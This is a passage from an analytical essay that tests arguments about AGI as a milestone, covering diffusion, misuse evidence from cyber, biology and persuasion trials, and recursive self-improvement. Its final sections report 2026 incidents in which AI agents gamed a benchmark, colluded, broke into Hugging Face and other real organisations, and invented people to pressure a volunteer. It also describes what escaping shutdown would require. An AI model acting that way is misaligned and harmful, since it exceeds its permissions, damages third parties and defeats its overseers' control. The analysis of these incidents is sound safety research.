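2. No definition of AGI lets anyone tell, when a company releases a system, that it has crossed a line where large effects begin.
3. AI changes the economy through diffusion, its spread into everyday use across firms and institutions, and diffusion takes decades.
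4. Whether a system could cause a catastrophe depends less on its capability than on its power, meaning the access and permissions that people give it.
5. So a declaration of AGI gives businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to act.

The third and fourth premises come from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a paper the two wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", and contrast their view of AI with treating it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

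### The comparison with the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project's goal of building the first atomic bombs fits the first premise. An explosion left no doubt that the scientists had succeeded, and using the bomb helped end the Second World War quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think many people expect AGI to be just as unmistakable and to change the world just as fast.

Requiring a milestone to have prompt effects may be too strict. When chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, nothing outside physics changed at first. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter rightly warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to a bomb. An event with large but slow effects may give people good reason to start preparing at once.

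The best reply is that Roosevelt learned something new when he was told about fission, whereas a declaration of AGI would mostly label test results that people had already seen. This is convincing for announcements like Huang's, which included no new evidence, but less so if a company has kept an important result to itself.

For the second premise, Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions into three kinds and find a different fault in each.

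| Basis of the definition | Example | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the world | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | It describes the state of the world as well as the system, so people can apply it only in retrospect |
| Inner workings | Understanding causes or planning as people do | Researchers can't easily observe these, and AI may transform society before it has all of them |
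| Behaviour in tests | High scores on exam questions | Developers can raise the scores without making the system useful |

They take the definition based on effects most seriously because they care about effects. In their example, a system can't do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, if society forbids it to run large experiments on people. They therefore call it a category error to use laboratory tests to judge whether a system outperforms people at their jobs.

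This goes too far, because a field trial could compare a system with a human researcher who has the same limited permissions. Such a trial could reveal a lot about the system's ability, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it wouldn't show the system's effects after thousands of hospitals have changed their rules and routines.

People can disagree even about a system they have all used, because they have different tasks in mind. An agent like o3 might be poor at chess but beat every human by downloading a chess program. Someone who thinks of tasks like that will be impressed, while someone who thinks of booking a complicated trip, where a mistake costs money, may see little progress.

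Some company leaders have moved away from the term for other reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" imprecise and loaded with associations from science fiction. He still expects something like a threshold, which he describes in more detail. Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in a 2025 interview, quoted in *Why there is no AGI* by the blogger natlikethat, because people define it in different ways. He thought the continuing growth in models' abilities mattered more. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about the definitions, but they think this growth matters much less than what people do with those abilities.

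### How long diffusion takes

Narayanan returned to the third premise in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) divides the path from a new ability to its economic effects into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations change how they work. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun.

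The electrification of factories shows why adopting a new technology is slow. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. At first, owners replaced only the steam engine with electric power, which brought little benefit. The large gains came decades later, when they had learned to put power wherever they needed it and to arrange the building around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. Narayanan expects companies that treat AI agents as drop-in replacements for employees to be similarly disappointed.

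One obstacle is reliability. If an agent completes 70% of tasks, it may succeed every time on the same 70%, or it may have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A firm could safely hand the first agent the invoices it always gets right, but someone would have to check all of the second agent's work. Standard benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

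Another obstacle is that AI may speed up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and maintaining it. A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the overall effect:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If coding is a third of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer finishes the whole job only 1.43 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the engineer would finish only 1.5 times faster.

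The evidence on adoption is mixed. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%, although adoption often speeds up partway through. Individuals have adopted AI much faster. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release.

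Counting users can exaggerate how much has changed, because someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as someone who uses it all day. According to older figures that Narayanan cites in slides for the World Bank, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* shows a similar gap inside companies. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Some of the benefit may have gone to customers through lower prices, and the 37% figure doesn't measure whether the effects grew at firms that already had them. Still, the survey provides little evidence that agents were rapidly raising profits at more companies.

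These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, in which people adopt a product long before organisations change around it. They are weaker evidence that the change will take decades, because someone who expects large effects in 2029 would also expect rapid adoption and modest earnings in 2026.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict "speed limits". There is good reason to doubt that AI will spread as slowly as electric motors did. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't help a factory owner redesign the factory, a capable AI system could help a company redesign its work, write the software that connects its old systems and train its staff.

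Narayanan replies that the remaining barriers, including regulation and the unwritten knowledge of each profession, are outside the laboratory. However quickly someone invents a medicine, its clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. But some barriers are easier to reduce than others. AI could plausibly cut the time needed to connect two databases from months to days, but it couldn't measure a five-year survival rate in one year. Diffusion might therefore be quick in accounting and slow in medicine, and a single forecast of "decades" would be wrong for one of them.

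In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that the premise also has a limit, because an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hacker, for example, doesn't need a training budget or a new labour law. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether society can strengthen its defences. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, agrees with them about the job market but not about the dangers.

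Narayanan and Kapoor also use diffusion to argue against a race between countries to build AGI. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to develop AI, so they expect any lead to be short. In 2025, they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones and thought the United States' real advantage was in putting technology to use, because of its cloud computing and better-trained workforce. If diffusion takes several decades, a lead of a few months would matter little. But their argument is much stronger for trade than for the balance of power, because they left military AI out of their analysis. An army can adopt a new weapon by order, and a few months' lead could matter in a war.

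### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that warnings about AGI often confuse a model's capability with its power. Suppose a company runs the same AI model in two places. In one, it answers questions in a chat window, and in the other, it can spend money from the company's bank account and give orders to suppliers. The model is equally capable in both places but has far more power in the second.

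Kapoor and Narayanan take Amodei's description of powerful AI as an example. He first lists capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult programs from scratch, then adds that the system can act on the internet, order materials and direct experiments. Developers and their customers decide whether to allow those actions. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that people could keep AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it became, so there was no critical point at which control would become impossible.

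One objection is that competition will push firms to give AI systems power quickly, because a company that checks every decision may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that firms have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation should reinforce those reasons where necessary. They point to self-driving cars, whose makers can lose customers and permits after a serious accident.

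That reply works best when the firm itself would suffer from a failure. Suppose that removing human checks saves a company $10 million a year but creates a 1% annual chance of an accident that would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The company's expected annual loss is $5 million, so removing the checks is profitable. The expected annual loss to the company and everyone else combined is $55 million. A law that made the company pay for all the harm would reverse its decision if it could afford to pay, but might not if it would go bankrupt first.

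Narayanan and Kapoor now emphasize liability. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that lawmakers should make this clear. The paper responds to incidents that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their intended limits. In the most notable one, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

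The incidents are a problem for the fourth premise because nobody had decided to give the agents that access. The agents used their capability to gain power. Capability and power are different, but a more capable system can find a way out of a poorly secured environment where a weaker one might stay.

The two authors partly accept this. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they no longer write as though AI could easily be controlled at every level of capability. They describe control of AI agents as an unsolved problem and say people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment. They want better methods, practical tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies to make sure staff use those tools.

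The AI Futures Project goes further and says that control isn't enough without *alignment*, meaning that a system's goals fit what people want. The 2026 attack, which known methods would have stopped, shows that companies can neglect available precautions, and this weakens the argument from business incentives. It doesn't settle whether control is enough, because it shows neither that control is bound to fail nor that the same methods would contain a much more capable system.

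Narayanan has a separate objection to relying on alignment. He would consider it a disaster for human dignity and democratic government if AI systems, even perfectly aligned ones, owned companies and hired and fired people. He wants politics to prevent this. People who share his aim can still worry that the change would come through many small permissions, each of which seemed sensible to the firm that granted it.

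### AI that conducts AI research

The most serious objection to the argument is that one threshold might mark a discontinuity in AI progress. If AI systems could do AI research without people, they might build better systems, which would then build even better ones. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*.

A feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research leads to an explosion in their ability only if the research doesn't get harder too quickly. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the ability of its research systems, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doublings would take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, so any number of them would fit within two years. But if each doubling also makes the next one twice as hard, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes 12 months.

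Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely, but they concede that they could be wrong and that self-improvement might have sudden effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow. They therefore think early warning of self-improvement is important. They add that definitions of AGI don't provide this warning, because AGI could arrive long before self-improvement or long after it. A system could outperform most office workers without inventing a better way to train a model, and a system that excels at AI research could be bad at running a shop.

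Toner reaches a similar conclusion about vocabulary, suggesting that anyone who expects AI to change everything at some point should name that milestone, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why it would have that effect.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share. Despite this increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

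Amdahl's law suggests that the two findings are compatible. Suppose AI makes some share of a company's research 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Share of the research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---:|---:|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

The 26% row is only an illustration, because leading a piece of work doesn't mean finishing it 100 times faster. But the table shows why modest results so far are weak evidence about full automation. Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last tenth of the work. A company's automated share could rise steadily for years with little effect on its pace, and then the pace could jump.

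The last tenth may also be the hardest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues looked for the missing abilities by giving AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to work. The original authors, who had thought about the questions for months, judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

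The agents could do the engineering but showed poor research judgement. They suggested directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them based on low-quality or artificial data. Within a day, they had given up their most ambitious aims. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half their budget for using AI models unspent.

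Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, were known for doubting that explosive progress was near. They acknowledge this and recruited colleagues with other views. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result is better evidence about which parts of research are hard for AI than about how long they will stay hard.

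Narayanan expects AI to improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making a model run faster. He doubts that this will produce creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. He also notes that "recursive self-improvement" could mean anything from an automated search for better settings, which researchers have had for years, to replacing everyone worldwide who contributes to AI. This milestone can therefore be as ambiguous as AGI, and a company announcing that it had reached it would need to say what it meant.

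In the keynote, he treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. He agrees that AGI is already here in one economic sense, because existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better. He also argues that superintelligence would run into limits that no amount of thinking can remove, such as the chaos in the atmosphere that prevents anyone from forecasting the exact weather a year ahead.

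These distinctions support his claim that nothing a company does in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, but they don't rule out other sudden changes. If a company's systems began improving ten times faster, they might become much better at breaking into computers before a single hospital had changed its software, and regulators would learn little about this month's system from last month's safety tests.

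Fully automated AI research is therefore a better candidate for a milestone than AGI, though outsiders would find it hard to observe. Narayanan presents his framework as correct "unless and until" such a break occurs. A government that accepts his argument can ignore a press release about AGI, but it has good reason to require AI companies to report regularly on how much of their research still depends on people.

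## The argument that misuse does not require general intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for institutions to adopt AI. An attacker may not have to wait for AGI either. Someone who wants to steal a company's data needs a system that is good at breaking into computers, and the theft does the same harm even if that system can't count the people in a photograph.

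The argument is about misuse, meaning harm that a person uses an AI system to cause. It has three steps:

1. Causing any particular harm takes a limited set of abilities.
2. AI systems acquire abilities unevenly.
3. Therefore, a system can have every ability that some serious harm requires and still fail tests of general intelligence.

The first two steps show only that this can happen. An attack is a series of tasks, and it stops at the first one that nobody involved can do. Every serious harm might require at least one task that stays out of reach until a system is close to AGI.

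An attacker can misuse a system that lacks some of the abilities an attack requires, because the attacker can supply them. Suppose an attack takes ten abilities and a would-be attacker has four. A system that supplies the other six makes the attack possible, even though it couldn't carry out the attack alone. For example, a person can keep notes for a model that has no long-term memory.

### Kinds of AI that might come before AGI

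After defining AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues list other important kinds of AI, some of which they think could arrive before or after it.

| Kind | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids |
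| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| Recursive AI | Do all the work of AI research and development without people, and create markedly better systems |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human mental performance in virtually all domains |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

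Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI are the best examples for the argument that misuse does not require general intelligence, since each needs depth in only a few fields. Superintelligence and Replacement AI both require enormous breadth, so it is hard to see how either could come before AGI.

Pandemic AI could also come after AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition of AGI, but producing a pathogen takes laboratory work. A machine that matched a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities would still need physical skills, or a willing person, to do that work.

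Both definitions describe an AI that does the whole job. People could misuse a weaker system that does only part of it, so evidence about misuse has to cover what people achieve with AI as well as what AI achieves alone.

### Cyberattacks

The best measurements of AI's ability to attack computer networks come from "The Last Ones", a simulation that the British government's AI Security Institute built to test advanced models. It has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking control of all of it, and its designers estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a model had completed the simulation for the first time. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder gives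 the average for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Reported in | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |

With only ten attempts per version, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If both had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, their results would differ by at least three successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The complete runs are much firmer evidence than the difference between the versions.

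Small gains in reliability can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish three attempts in ten, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish six in ten. A model may therefore seem harmless until shortly before it becomes dangerous.

The simulation is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

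A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an attack on an industrial control system and is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by Cyberwarfare AI. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute, but this network was also undefended.

Whether these results came before AGI depends on the definition. GPT-5.5 could take over a simulated network, but it probably fell far short of people at learning unfamiliar games, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness in July. By the looser standard of Chen and colleagues, however, the best models were already generally intelligent in February, so their later successes can't have come before AGI. That standard doesn't make AGI a more useful warning sign,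 because the label would have applied both to models that couldn't finish the simulation and to models that could.

Real attackers have also used AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

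These percentages measure the amount of work, not its importance. People chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign took place around the time of GPT-5, which had an AGI score of 57%. Nobody scored the Claude models on the same test, but a score close to 100% would be surprising.

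A year later, this way of working had spread beyond one government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several individual criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One operator, whom the company links to Russian espionage, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

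The attackers in these cyber cases all used models weaker than Claude Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. This is further evidence that criminals can benefit from AI well short of the best available.

### Biological weapons

The evidence from biology is much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together represent how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no teaching except safety training and a short introduction to using AI.

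The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that AI made people worse at the tasks.

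The trial also does not show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. If 20% of people can complete a task using only the internet, the estimate with AI is 28%, with a range from 15% to 52%. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

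These results should reassure anyone who thought that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned more by watching and practising than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Unlike the experts who write biology benchmarks, beginners may also struggle to notice when an answer is wrong or to think of the right follow-up question.

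But the trial is weaker evidence about other users and newer models. A trained biologist already has the practical skills the beginners lacked, so a system with only some of the necessary abilities might help the biologist more. The newest models in the trial date from August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their design may also make the work look easier than it is, because they supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately.

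Developers have since assigned formal risk levels to their models for biology, but these are judgements about what a model might enable and can't replace a trial with people. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found unnamed people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This is evidence that some people want such help, but it doesn't show how much the models would have advanced their work.

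### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. The researchers, mostly from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

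| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try hard. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As part of the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

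The AI's advantage came largely from speed and quantity. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. This fits the argument about partial sets of abilities, because the AI won by writing far faster than people and did not need to match them at everything else.

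Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants were poor at telling which persuaders had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

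Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

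These experiments demonstrate an ability to persuade, but they don't show that it caused harm. Raising money for a children's charity is usually good, and the same skill is dangerous only if someone uses it for fraud or propaganda and can get people to listen. Participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in a policy conversation. If a campaign had such conversations with one voter in ten, and the effect after ten months was again 1.9 points, average agreement across all voters would rise by only 0.19 points. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

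### Planning, practical skill and persistence

A critic could accept all these results and still doubt the argument. Real attacks take planning, practical skill, weeks of persistence and the ability to adapt when something goes wrong. A system that could do all of that might not be far from AGI.

The biology trial supports this criticism, since practical skill seems to have been a large part of what the beginners lacked. The espionage campaign also gives it some support, since Anthropic attributes the attackers' success partly to improvements in models' general capability, including their ability to follow complex instructions and understand context. Dangerous abilities may depend on considerable breadth, even if they don't require as much as AGI does.

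But a human attacker can supply the planning and persistence. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that high-risk attackers now differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, or how well they organised the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. AI has therefore replaced scarce technical skill, but attackers still need organising skill, which is also scarce. Many more people may be able to organise an attack than could have written the software for it, though nobody has measured how many more.

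The criticism becomes stronger as the harm gets larger. One person and a few AI agents can steal a company's records in hours. Keeping a country's electricity off while engineers work to restore it would require much more adaptation over a longer period. The argument is therefore stronger for serious crimes than for the catastrophes that many people who worry about AGI have in mind.

### Defenders have the same tools

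AI can also find weaknesses for the people who want to fix them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious software flaws than their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. These increases came after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in less than three weeks.

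Epoch AI notes that some of this increase may come from a surge in spending, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. When the developers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An attacker with the same model might not have found much either.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the update. A software company may release a fix in a day, while a small hospital may take months to install it. Attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime, and they need only one organisation that hasn't installed the fix. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

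Defence may be harder in the other fields. A new vaccine usually takes far longer to test than a software update, and Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that people can protect themselves by spotting false claims. Better defences would reduce the harm from misuse, but misuse would still not require AGI.

### Who produced the evidence

Much of the evidence about real attacks comes from Anthropic, which sells the product that the attackers used. Outsiders can't check its estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work. Admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing for a company but also advertises how powerful the product is, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, which are weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

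Outside tests broadly support this account. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, but some of the scores came from developers. The AI Security Institute ran its own simulations, though it depends on companies for early access to their models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the biology trial. Its representative sat on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. The persuasion researchers published their data and code but kept most of the transcripts private, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

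### How strongly each field supports the argument

In cybersecurity, independent tests and reports of real attacks both strongly support the argument in cases of theft and espionage against weakly defended organisations. Data theft can seriously harm a company whether or not the software used is generally intelligent. The evidence is much less conclusive for attacks on defended infrastructure, so it doesn't establish that Cyberwarfare AI already exists.

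Persuasion is strong evidence that a system can beat experts at a socially important skill without being an AGI, but weak evidence of serious harm. To establish serious harm, researchers would need to show that AI can reach large numbers of people who haven't agreed to a conversation, and that the effects on their behavior last.

The evidence for the argument is weakest in biology. In the only large trial, people with almost no training used models that are now out of date, and the benefit was modest at most. A trial with current models and trained biologists could change this assessment considerably. Until someone runs one, the claim that Pandemic AI could arrive before AGI rests mainly on the logic of the argument.

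## Harm without a malicious user

AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, may go beyond its instructions while doing an ordinary task. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government all reported cases of this in the summer of 2026. Many people using AI for legitimate purposes may also together cause damage that none of them chose.

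### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack that no human had told them to carry out, on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

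The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Most of the agents had already got the right code by cheating, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's program didn't check their method, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

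Some agents noted that they might be doing something wrong. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but continued because of its goal. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took login credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no sign of tampering with public models and datasets, though the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging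 Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

People at OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. One OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

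METR's account is the most independent one available, but its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report.

### Anthropic's and the British government's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left them with access.

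| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data at a company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Considered that the attack might be real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
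| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. That is a fair description of the research model, which stopped when it learned the truth, but much less so of Opus 4.7. Anthropic is encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but accepts that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

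The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

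Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left online. The figures also don't show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the developers' misuse filters were off and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

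Other cases suggest that the problem extends beyond these three organisations' tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic (2026) describes a case outside testing in which an agent published a personal attack on a software project volunteer who had rejected its code, to change his mind.

### What lasting loss of control would require

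None of this depended on whether the models were AGI. OpenAI says the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was far below human level. The agents needed to be good at hacking and very persistent. A company that waited for an agreed announcement of AGI before securing its tests would have secured them too late to prevent this.

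The damage was limited, however, partly because the agents ran on computers that other people controlled. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert. To escape control for good, agents would have to keep working after their developers tried to shut them down. They would need copies of themselves elsewhere, computing power and a way to avoid being found. Such agents would be close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call Self-Sustaining AI.

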